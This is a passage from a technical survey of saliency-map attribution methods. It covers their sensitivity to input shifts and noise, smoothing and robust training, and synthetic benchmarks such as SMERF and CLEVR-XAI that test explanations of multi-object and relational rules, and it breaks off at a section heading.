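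Kindermans and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits, with black as 0 and white as 1. They then made a second copy that took the same digits on a scale from −1 for black to 0 for white, with its biases adjusted to compensate. Both copies were 98.3 per cent accurate. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two, because the weights were the same and the same neurons were active. Gradient times input gave different maps, because it gives any pixel with a value of zero a score of zero, and those pixels are black in the first copy and white in the second. The maps from the simplest form of LRP also changed, as did those from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave the same maps, because the baseline shifted from 0 to −1 along with the image. SmoothGrad's maps changed only if those of the method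 it was averaging did.

Shifts like this are routine in preparing data, so two teams could publish different maps for what is effectively the same network. Integrated Gradients uses only the difference between input and baseline and the slopes between them, so its map stays the same if both shift together and the model compensates. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls this property affine scale invariance and gives the example of a model that takes temperature as an input, where temperature should get the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states that the baseline has to shift too. Integrated Gradients therefore fails with a baseline of zeros because the baseline was left at 0 after 0 had stopped meaning black. With gradient times input and simple LRP, the method itself is at fault, because the zero point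 is built into the formula and the user can't move it.

Moving the baseline helps only when the shift is known. Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard pattern to every digit and corrected the biases again. A uniformly black baseline no longer matched the data, and the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients map. PatternAttribution, a relative of LRP that estimates its reference point from the covariance of the data, was unaffected. Normalising the data first would undo these shifts, but Kindermans and colleagues doubt that it would deal with every transformation. Arras and colleagues showed with rendered scenes that the baseline matters a good deal even without a shift.

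### Small changes to the picture

Adding noise to a picture is a less clean test, since the input really is different afterwards, but it is closer to what happens in practice. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure the largest change in the map relative to the change in the input, over all inputs x′ close to x:

L(x) = max ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

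Adding random noise to an MNIST digit barely changed the network's confidence, but the saliency maps varied considerably, especially those from LIME and occlusion. The network's confidence was 0.7308 on a photograph of a bull mastiff and 0.7307 on a nearly indistinguishable copy, yet the two gradient maps looked very different.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They moved every pixel value up or down at random by 8 brightness levels and compared the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the saliency maps before and after. The overlap averaged under 30 per cent for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

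Much of the ranking still remained, since two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would overlap by only about 2 per cent. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact and disturbed only local patches. The maps may still be good enough for a user who wants to know roughly which part of the photograph mattered, but they are not reliable enough for reading meaning into individual pixels. People can also distort maps deliberately, and far more severely, without changing the prediction.

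### Why a small step can turn the map around

The function f = max(x₁, x₂) shows how this can happen. A network can compute it with one ReLU, as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the input (1.01, 1.00), the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so x₁ gets all the attribution. At (1.00, 1.01), the output is again 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros flips in the same way, from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01). A model that compares the cup's position with the plate's may well contain steps like this, and its map for "left" could then jump from one object to the other while its answer does not change.

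Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, explain the jump by curvature. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. For the maximum, this surface is a line with a right-angled corner at (1.01, 1.01), and going round the corner turns the perpendicular by 90 degrees. ReLU networks have many such kinks. To get a bound, Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

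softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

The larger β is, the closer softplus comes to ReLU. If n(p) is the gradient at p, scaled to length 1, then for two nearby points p and q on the surface

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| d(p, q) ≤ βC d(p, q)

where λ_max is the strongest curvature in the area, d is the distance along the surface, and C depends on the weights. Two pictures that look almost the same can still be far apart along a curved surface, which loosens the bound further.

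Ghorbani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the approximate change in the gradient for a small change in the input. In a linear model the Hessian is zero, so the gradient map never changes. In a nonlinear model, tiny changes to many pixels can add up, so the maps for larger images should be more fragile. In their experiments, maps for the small CIFAR-10 images were sturdier than those for ImageNet images. They also found that the direction in which the map changes fastest is often nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the score changes fastest, which is why the map can change a lot while the prediction stays the same.

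### Smoothing the map

If kinks are the problem, smoothing them should help. Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus only while computing the map and leave the trained network unchanged. A β of around 1 worked well in their experiments. They also prove that, for a one-layer network, SmoothGrad's averaging of the gradient over a suitable noise distribution gives exactly the softplus gradient. In deeper networks the two methods produce similar-looking maps, but softplus needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

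However, the smoothed map describes a different function. In the example of the maximum, softplus with β = 1 gives a gradient of about (0.502, 0.498) at the first point and (0.498, 0.502) at the second, so the gradient no longer jumps between them. But the softened function returns about 1.70 at both points, where the original returns 1.01. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call this kind of discrepancy an explanation gap. They argue that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels and that a smoothed map hides this.

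### Training the network for stable maps

Changing the network itself avoids this gap, because the map and the prediction then come from the same function. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) trained with softplus from the start, used weight decay to keep the weights small, and added a penalty on the size of the Hessian to the training loss. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per input value, so they estimated its size from random directions.

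They tested this on CIFAR-10 with noise whose standard deviation was 2.5 per cent of the input range. The table gives the average correlation between the saliency maps for the clean and noisy versions of each image.

| Method | Ordinary network | Network trained for stable maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
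| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP (mainly the positive-only rule) | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Every method improved. Moderate settings kept the accuracy comparable, while strong weight decay cut it drastically. The gains are encouraging, but the ranking of the methods is a bigger concern. The two steadiest methods on the ordinary network are Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the positive-only rule, which Sixt and colleagues found to be almost insensitive to the upper layers. Some of their steadiness probably comes from this insensitivity.

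Adversarial training, which trains the network on slightly altered pictures chosen to make it fail, is another candidate. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) argues that it may make gradient maps both less sensitive and more faithful. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found more mixed results on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier under random noise. But it worsened relative output stability, which is the change in the map divided by the change in the network's class scores (lower is better). For the gradient on Fashion MNIST, this ratio rose from 11.03 to 13.12. Part of this increase may come from the denominator, since adversarial training teaches a network to keep its scores steady, which raises the ratio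 even if the map changes no more than before.

Their remedy is to smooth the feature maps inside the network during adversarial training. A block after the first layer or group of layers blurs each feature map A with a Gaussian filter G, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights W, and adds the result back:

A_new = A + W·G(A)

Maps became even steadier under noise, and relative output stability, where lower is better, improved to 11.77 in the same example compared with adversarial training alone. It was still worse than for the ordinarily trained network in all six combinations of dataset and method in the main comparison. The later comparison of filters lists 4.16 instead of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, which would beat the ordinary network's 4.25. On ImageNette, mean and median filters beat ordinary training for the gradient method, scoring 2.52 and 2.55 against 2.74.

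Accuracy on ImageNette fell from 96.3 per cent to 70.8 with adversarial training, and to 66.6 with adversarial training and smoothing together. On the other two datasets it fell by about ten points. Scores on a removal test of faithfulness mostly held steady or improved, though the score for Integrated Gradients on Fashion MNIST fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps for 20 pictures from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision averaged 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Their trust in the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. Fifty-eight per cent chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand. This is evidence that the maps are more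 plausible, and one student's reason was that the map "better matches the object". It is also a little alarming that the students put more trust in the classifications of networks that were wrong about twice as often.

### Does an unstable map have to be wrong?

In the constant-shift experiment, the function is the same before and after, so a change in the map can't reflect anything about the function. The case is less clear when noise is added to the input. Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods they tested, arguing that the gradient correctly measures sensitivity at each input and that the fragility is in the network. *ExSum* (2022) makes the same point with a decision tree that sends an input of 2.99 down one branch and 3.01 down another. If the two branches use completely different features, a correct explanation has to change abruptly.

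This defence works for a gradient read as a slope, but less well for a map read as a list of what contributed. In the example of the maximum, a score of zero for x₂ suggests that x₂ did nothing, yet if x₁ dropped to zero, x₂ would hold the output at 1.00. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders of switching the inputs on, gives 0.51 and 0.50 at the first point and 0.50 and 0.51 at the second, so its map hardly changes for the same function and step. A jump in a gradient map therefore shows that the slope has changed, but is weak evidence that the model has started relying on something else.

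Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the purpose of a saliency map determines whether it should stay the same when the prediction does. Someone debugging a model probably wants the map to show every influence, including noise that the model should have ignored. Someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs to see what the model uses consistently, and may want the map to be even steadier than the model. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects to scoring attribution methods with adversarially altered images, because the score then depends on how robust the model is. It proposes comparing maps for inputs that the model treats as similar.

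Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show how hard it is to tell whether the network or the saliency method makes a map unstable. They trained three networks on chest X-rays and measured how much the highlighted areas before and after fine-tuning overlapped, using only X-rays that all three had classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each cell separately, InceptionV3 was the most stable at 0.777, followed by DenseNet201 at 0.699. With Grad-CAM++, another variant, DenseNet201 led InceptionV3 by 0.690 to 0.643. ResNet50V2 came last both times. Some of the change in the maps may accurately reflect changes in the networks, since fine-tuning alters their weights, but a developer who wanted the network with the most stable explanations would choose a different one depending on the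 method.

A map that explains nothing can also easily be stable. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested maps of a detector for AI-generated photographs and included a blob in the centre of the picture as a control. Noise can't move the blob, because the blob doesn't depend on the detector. On fully generated photographs, the blob did worse than a random map at finding regions whose removal changed the detector's score.

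## Synthetic scenes in which the relevant objects are known

A saliency map can be stable and depend on the network's weights and still be wrong. Checking whether it is right requires knowing what the network used, and nobody knows this for a network trained on photographs. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) give the example of a network that infers a baseball bat from a hitter and a glove. A map covering the bat would look right but be wrong. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) argues that photographs have no well-defined ground truth for this reason.

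Several groups therefore generate their own pictures to control which objects can affect the answer. Two of these benchmarks, SMERF and CLEVR-XAI, include answers that depend on more than one object, and their results for these answers seem to support opposite conclusions.

### A letter and two boxes

SMERF, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, uses 64 by 64 pixel pictures with a black background. A picture can contain a white letter (A or B), a big box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4, at random positions that do not overlap. The letter stands for the bat, and the boxes for the hitter and the glove. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, giving 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, which Kim and colleagues call buckets. Pictures in the same bucket differ only in where the objects are.

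Each of seven rules labels every bucket 0 or 1, and a convolutional network learns the rule from the labelled pictures. FR stands for full reliance on the boxes, NR for no reliance, and CR for conditional reliance, where one object determines which other object matters.

| Setting | Rule | Buckets with a label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple-FR | 1 if the big box is present, otherwise 0 | 12 |
| Simple-NR | 0 for A, 1 for B | 8 |
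| Complex-FR | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | 12 |
| Complex-CR1 | With the small box: 1 if the big box is present, otherwise 0. Without it: 0 for A, 1 for B | 10 |
| Complex-CR2 | With the big box: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0. Without it: 0 for A, 1 for B | 10 |
| Complex-CR3 | With the small box: 0 for A, 1 for B. Without it: 1 if the big box is present, otherwise 0 | 10 |
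| Complex-CR4 | With the big box: 0 for A, 1 for B. Without it: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 | 10 |

Kim and colleagues then tested each network on new pictures from every bucket. Some buckets differ by a single object, so a network that gets them all right must respond to that object where the rule makes it relevant and ignore it elsewhere. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent in most buckets and 90 per cent in the lowest. These results are much better evidence about what a network uses than an annotator's outline.

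Two scores compare a map with the rule:

P = score on the relevant objects / total score of the map

S = score on the irrelevant objects / total score of the map

P and S add up to at most 1, and any remainder lies on the background. Kim and colleagues count a map as a success if P is above 0.5 and as a failure if S is larger than P. The big box fills 2.4 per cent of the picture, so a map of random scores would have a P far below 0.5. They prefer P and S to the usual overlap measure, which keeps only the highest-scoring pixels. In their example, a map gives each pixel of the relevant object a score of 1 and each pixel of an irrelevant one 0.8. P is then 0.75 and S is 0.24, but the overlap measure gives a perfect 1 and 0, because every pixel it keeps lies on the relevant object.

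The tests covered 15 variants of ten methods. On the one-object rules, most variants averaged above 0.5, except the gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet, an older method related to Guided Backpropagation. Only one variant, a form of DeepLIFT, succeeded in every bucket for both rules. P also fell as the number of objects in the picture grew, even though the rule stayed the same. When an irrelevant letter appeared next to the big box, part of the box's score moved to the letter.

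### Rules that combine objects

On the multi-object rules, the average P fell for every method. It fell to near the threshold for Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, and further for Grad-CAM. LRP with the ε-rule (signed contributions plus a small stabilising constant) succeeded in every bucket for only one of the five rules, Complex-FR, and no other method did so for any rule.

On Complex-CR2, most methods succeeded when only the small box was present, where the letter decides the answer. All of them failed in buckets with only the big box or with both boxes, where the letter has no effect. The worst bucket for 13 of the 15 variants was the one with the big box and the letter B, where most of them gave more score to the letter than to the box. The methods may therefore succeed and fail for the same reason, which is that they give score to the letter whether or not it affects the answer.

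Under a conditional rule, it can be debatable which object is relevant. With a big box and an A, the answer is 0, and it stays 0 if either object is removed. With a big box and a B, the box is clearly the relevant object, because removing it changes the answer to 1, while swapping or removing the letter changes nothing. Most methods do worst on scenes of this second kind.

The choice of baseline may contribute to Integrated Gradients' poor results under Complex-CR1 and CR2. The method's natural baseline is an empty black picture, which the network never saw in training because it has no label in either case. This can't be the main cause, because the empty picture also has no label under Simple-NR, where Integrated Gradients does well.

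Object size also affects P and S. The small box has 16 pixels and the big one 100, so a map that colours all objects evenly gives the small box very little. Kim and colleagues checked for this by comparing average scores per pixel, and in some buckets the irrelevant objects still scored much higher than the relevant ones. The networks for the multi-object rules also had an extra convolutional layer, since smaller networks could not learn those rules, but the standard networks AlexNet and VGG16 showed the same drop. Adversarial training improved the gradient and SmoothGrad on the one-object rules but did not remove the drop. When the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums, every method scored far below the threshold in its worst bucket, even for one-object rules.

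Users therefore cannot tell from the map which rule a network follows. In slides for their conference talk, Kim and colleagues show maps from four networks for the same picture and ask whether any of the networks relies only on the letter. Two do, one relies on the big box, and one relies on both boxes. In the paper's examples, Integrated Gradients highlights essentially every object, whichever rule the network follows.

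Even a high P would not establish that a map shows the answer required two objects together, because P measures only whether the map avoids irrelevant objects. For the rule "both boxes", P adds up the score on the two boxes, so a map that colours only the big box gets a perfect 1.

### When something is missing

Under Complex-FR, a picture with only the big box gets the answer 0 because the small box is missing. Removing the big box would not change the answer, but adding a small box almost anywhere would, so the picture contains no object for the map to highlight. SMERF therefore lists no relevant object for nine of the 12 buckets under this rule, and Kim and colleagues compute no P for them. They count successes only in buckets that contain both a relevant and an irrelevant object. Only two Complex-FR buckets qualify, the ones with both boxes and a letter, so the one exception for LRP is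 based on just those two.

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline cannot mark a missing box, since every black pixel scores 0. The conditional rules have a milder form of the same problem. When the big box is present and the small box is missing, Complex-CR2 lists the big box as relevant, although the small box's absence is just as necessary for the answer.

An absence can have a location if the missing object, when present, always appears in the same place. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a task with a T-shaped block near the top left for one class and an L-shaped block near the bottom right for the other. An empty top left corner is as informative as a filled bottom right one, so their ground-truth mask includes both places in every picture. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, train networks on logical rules such as AND and OR, using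 short lists of inputs instead of pictures. A "false" input to an AND rule has its own slot in the list, so a saliency method can mark it.

This matters for relations because many questions about them have negative answers. If the cup is not to the left of the plate, the map can highlight the cup and the plate, but no pixels correspond to "not left".

### Questions about rendered scenes

CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark of Arras and colleagues, is closer to the questions about the cup and the plate. It has 10,000 rendered pictures of three to ten objects on a grey floor. The objects vary in shape, colour, size and material, and often partly hide one another. It also has 39,761 simple questions about one object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and 100,000 complex questions that involve spatial relations, comparisons, counting and logical operators.

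The network that answers them is a Relation Network, designed for comparing things. A small convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of cells o_i, and another network turns the question into a vector q. The model then processes every pair of cells together with the question, adds up the results and computes the answer:

answer = f(Σ_i Σ_j g(o_i, o_j, q))

Here f and g are small fully connected networks. The model correctly answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions and 93.3 per cent of the complex ones. Each picture comes with about 14 questions, so a method has to produce different maps for the same picture depending on the question.

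Arras and colleagues use two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the ground-truth mask, the same formula as SMERF's P. Rank accuracy takes the K highest-scoring pixels, where K is the number of pixels in the mask, and gives the share of them that lie inside it:

mass accuracy = R_within / R_total

rank accuracy = |top K ∩ mask| / K

A few extreme pixels outside the mask can ruin the first measure but hardly affect the second.

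On simple questions, with a mask covering only the object the question is about, LRP scored 0.85 by mass and 0.72 by rank. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 and 0.53, Guided Backpropagation 0.58 and 0.53, the gradient 0.49 and 0.34, and Grad-CAM 0.09 and 0.17. The object fills 2.6 per cent of the picture on average, and a map that coloured all the objects evenly would score roughly 0.16 by mass. LRP and Integrated Gradients therefore clearly pick out the right object.

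Grad-CAM's low score is partly due to its coarse resolution. The layer sizes imply a final grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering over 300 pixels of a 128 by 128 picture, while the average small object has 189 pixels. On objects with more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55. The gradient's mass accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.82, so most of its errors also involved small or half-hidden objects.

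The mask assumes that the network used the named object, though nothing forced it to. Arras and colleagues tested this assumption with questions about colour, where the answer is visible only on the object. The scores barely changed (0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients), which supports the mask for simple questions, but there is no equivalent check for relational questions.

The maps also helped distinguish some mistakes that a developer would need to fix in different ways. When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown". Every method gave the ball a score of 0.0, and the maps highlighted a small brown cylinder instead. In another picture, the network called a small red object brown, but LRP put 0.88 of its score on that object, so the network had apparently found the right one but misread its colour.

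### Three masks for one relational question

Arras and colleagues could not decide on a single mask for the complex questions. One of these questions is about the objects that are the same size as a shiny sphere. A program finds the true answer by selecting the shiny objects, then the sphere among them, then the other objects of the sphere's size. The narrow mask contains only objects that the program has to identify uniquely, here the small brown sphere. The middle mask adds the objects in the last non-empty set before the answer, here a grey cube, a purple cylinder and a cyan cube, all small. The wide mask adds everything selected at any step, including a large purple cylinder selected only because it is shiny.

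Each mask could be considered correct, but each leaves something out. The narrow mask contains only one side of the comparison. The middle mask contains the objects that match but omits those the network had to reject for being too large. Even the wide mask would omit a large rubber object, although the network can only rule it out by comparing its size with the sphere's. A mask can only mark individual objects, not the "same size" relation between them.

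The table gives the mean mass accuracy for questions that the network answered correctly. The complex columns leave out counting questions, where the network was weaker, and existence questions whose answer is "no". Arras and colleagues discarded these existence questions because no object in the scene matches the answer, which is the same difficulty as with SMERF's missing box.

| Method | Simple, one object | Complex, narrow mask | Complex, middle mask | Complex, wide mask | Complex, all objects |
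| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

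The methods rank in much the same order on all the masks, which is reassuring for choosing a method. The absolute scores are harder to interpret. LRP leads Integrated Gradients by 0.15 on the narrow mask but by 0.04 on the wide one. The wide mask is also very easy to score well on, since it holds 4.8 of the 6.5 objects in an average picture. Based on the average mask sizes, a map that coloured all the objects evenly would score around 0.74 on the wide mask and about 0.32 on the narrow one. Integrated Gradients' score of 0.87 on the wide mask is therefore weaker evidence of selectivity than its 0.67 on the narrow one.

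Scores on single questions vary much more than the averages suggest. When the network was asked for the material of a large object to the left of a big purple ball, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 on the middle mask, LRP 0.97 and the gradient 0.63. On a question about a big ball on the right side of a blue metal object, the gradient scored 0.93, LRP 0.72 and Integrated Gradients 0.46. The network was highly confident in both answers.

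Both questions use a relation, but the maps explain the answer "metal" or "rubber". The relation only determines which object to look at, and the answer is visible on that object. A score of 0.99 shows that the map falls on the right objects, but not whether the network used the direction, because the mask would be identical if "left of" and "right of" selected the same object. Some of the complex questions ask for a comparison directly, such as whether two objects are the same colour, but the published averages pool them with the rest.

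### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency methods fail when an answer depends on several objects. Arras and colleagues find that, with the narrow mask, the best methods' scores drop by only 0.03 or 0.04 from simple questions to complex ones. Much of the difference between these findings comes from how the two groups set up the comparison.

SMERF and CLEVR-XAI differ most in their tasks. In SMERF, the answer is the combination itself, which no single object displays. Many CLEVR-XAI questions require the network to use several objects to find the right one, but the answer can then be read from that object alone. A map that mostly covers the final object can therefore score well without showing anything about how the network found it. SMERF's conditional rules are also unusually hard, because a letter that decides the answer in one image may have no effect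 in another.

The networks differ too. Kim and colleagues trained a separate network for each rule, and each takes only the picture as input. The Relation Network also takes the question as input and answers many different questions about the same picture, so training should favour suppressing whatever the question does not mention. That probably makes its maps cleaner. It would also explain why the maps from Guided Backpropagation match the question fairly well here, even though the method fails the randomisation test. Arras and colleagues suspect that the test is too far removed from the prediction itself. They also suggest that the insensitivity to upper layers reported by Sixt and colleagues may become dominant only in networks much deeper than their own 12-layer one.

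Then there is the tuning. Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and ten ways of combining the three colour channels, and kept whatever scored best on the simple questions. They say so openly, and note that in normal use nobody has a ground truth to tune against. Kim and colleagues did no such search. The effects are large:

- With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients drops to 0.27 and would have come ninth out of 11 by mass instead of third.
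- SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 by mass with the noise level and number of samples that its inventors recommend.
- LRP did best with the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and a special rule at the input. The ε-rule in every layer did very badly, although it was the one method to pass a multi-object rule in SMERF.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats sensitivity to the baseline as the result of an unstated choice, and sensitivity to LRP's rules could be explained the same way. The LRP score of 0.85 applies to one configuration on one network.

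Squaring the scores and adding them across colour channels gave the best mass accuracy for most methods. Squaring gives more weight to high scores. Suppose a map puts 60 per cent of its score evenly on the right object and 40 per cent evenly on a wrong one of the same size. SMERF's P would be 0.60, but after squaring, the right object's share is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. Two studies can therefore apply the same formula to the same map and get different numbers. Grad-CAM produces a single channel and did not get this increase.

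Finally, the headline result from Kim and colleagues is that methods fail in some buckets, while Arras and colleagues report means. On the narrow mask, Integrated Gradients had a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so many individual maps must have been poor. The SMERF result is probably more relevant to someone who has to rely on one map for one decision. CLEVR-XAI is more useful for choosing a method to apply to a large batch of pictures, as long as the network and settings are similar.

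### Benchmarks where the shapes themselves form a relation

In SMERF, the positions of the objects never matter, and in CLEVR-XAI the relation is usually a way to identify an object. One task in *XAI-TRIS* comes closer to testing a pure relation. Every picture contains both the T and the L at fixed places, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two shapes match in this respect. All four combinations are equally common, so neither shape alone gives any information about the class.

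The networks solved this task almost perfectly. But when the background was smooth noise, a simple edge detector matched the ground-truth mask better than nearly all of the 16 attribution methods. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best on the task because, as Clark and colleagues point out, they tend to recover the complete pattern of both shapes, and here both shapes are in every picture. The mask is therefore the same whether the answer is "same" or "different", so a fixed drawing of a T and an L would get a perfect score without any network.

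Suppose the inputs are two signs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 or −1, and the output is their product, x₁x₂. Gradient times input gives both inputs the score x₁x₂, so the scores are (1, 1) when the signs match and (−1, −1) when they differ. The sign of the scores gives the answer, but the study compares absolute values, as many published maps do, which makes the two cases look identical. Neither the signed nor the absolute scores show that the inputs mattered only as a pair, which interaction scores try to capture.

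Schwenke and Atzmueller studied such rules systematically, applying 14 attribution methods to small convolutional networks and transformers trained on 21 sets of logical rules. They added irrelevant inputs to every rule and counted how often a necessary input scored below the highest irrelevant one. Their main results use only networks that had learned the rule perfectly. Every method they analysed missed necessary information in some scenarios. Many performed worse when all the inputs were needed together, as with a true AND, than when any one of several was enough. This agrees with SMERF, and neither object size nor the background can explain the result here.

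### Disputes about what belongs in the mask

Benchmarks also disagree about what "relevant" means. For Kim and colleagues, an object is relevant if the network uses it. For Clark and colleagues, an input has to be statistically associated with the correct answer. The two come apart for suppressor variables, which carry no information about the answer but help the network remove noise from inputs that do. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two signals s₁ and s₂ and a disturbance d:

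x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The correct answer is the sign of s₁s₂, which a network can compute as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The gradient with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is rarely zero, so the gradient method assigns x₃ some importance. So do LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values. Gjølbye and colleagues count this as a false positive and propose a correction that brings the score of x₃ to zero. The correction makes sense for a scientist who wants to know where the signal is. But the network uses x₃ and would make mistakes without it, so a map that left it out would be less faithful to the network. A low score on *XAI-TRIS* with smooth backgrounds may partly reflect this difference in what counts as relevant.

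A more general worry is that attribution maps may highlight objects simply because they are conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three training sets. A watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in one set, on half of each in another, and on none in the third. All five attribution methods gave the watermark far more score than its area would suggest, whichever training set the network had seen. Whether the watermark was present explained over 45 per cent of the variation in its score, and the training set explained at most 3 per cent. Some of the score may be justified even for the network trained without watermarks, because its performance dropped somewhat when they appeared. The worry still applies to synthetic scenes, because white shapes on black and coloured solids on a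 grey floor are very conspicuous, and a map that simply follows contrast will highlight them. The benchmarks that best guard against this also include conspicuous objects the network should ignore.

A saliency map can highlight the right object without showing which of its properties mattered. *TextCAM* (2025) compares two models, one for shape and one for colour, on CLEVR pictures, and their Grad-CAM maps of a blue cube and a red ball are nearly identical. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, 2025) provides synthetic lung nodules whose roundness, edge sharpness and spikiness can be set separately. Such data can be used to test whether a model uses the right attribute, but all three attributes occupy the same few pixels.

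### Newer benchmarks and newer models

Recent benchmarks mostly vary the pictures. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places six kinds of geometric shape, some of them very small, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books to expose maps that are too coarse. *FunnyBirds* (2023) uses synthetic birds made of separate parts and compares the parts a map highlights with the smallest set the model needs for its prediction. In one of its examples, Grad-CAM highlights fewer parts than the model needs.

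Reusing an old benchmark for a new network can change what it measures. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) used CLEVR-XAI pictures with a ResNet-18, a standard classifier. Because this network cannot read questions, the study replaced them with a single task, whether metal or rubber objects dominate the scene, and used all the objects as the mask. The study's two variants of the same method ranked in opposite orders on this task and on *XAI-TRIS*. The variant that did better on the CLEVR pictures relies on a pattern averaged over the whole dataset, which helps because objects of the dominant material tend to occupy similar regions. A map can apparently do well on this version without depending much on the individual picture, although the original questions mainly tested that dependence.

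It is harder to establish which objects are relevant for vision-language models, which answer free-form questions about pictures, because one cannot retrain such a model on 12 buckets to make it follow a rule. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares attribution methods on Qwen3-VL-8B across six sets of visual reasoning problems, but scores them by inserting and deleting tokens, so the results depend on how the model reacts to incomplete pictures. The check that Kim and colleagues ran on their networks would also work here. One can render the same scene twice, with a single object moved or removed, and see whether the model's answer changes. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026) generated 5,424 scenes that would suit this check, made of simple shapes with known left, right, above and below relations, though it used them to study attention. *CREG* (2026) replaces masks with a measure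 of whether a map's scores have a directional structure when the model answers a spatial question, which a map could not satisfy just by colouring both objects.

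## Explaining a comparison by pairs of regions or by rules

A saliency map gives every part of a picture a score of its own. Two small functions show what this leaves out:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2

Let 1 mean that an object is in the picture and 0 that it is missing. Then f is a rule that requires both objects, the kind on which ordinary maps did badly in SMERF, while g adds half a point for each object independently. Both functions rise from 0 for an empty baseline to 1 when both objects are present. Along the straight line from the baseline to the picture, the slope of f with respect to either input rises from 0 to 1, averaging ½, while the slope of g stays at ½. Integrated Gradients therefore gives each object ½ in both cases. Shapley values do too, because under f the object added second adds the whole point, and each object is second in one of the two orders. The maps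 for f and g are therefore identical, even though only f requires both objects.

The difference appears when we compare all four combinations of present and missing:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for f and 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0 for g. The result is an interaction score, which belongs to the pair rather than to either object alone. It can be negative when either object is enough, as with max(x₁, x₂), where it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

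### Matching two images

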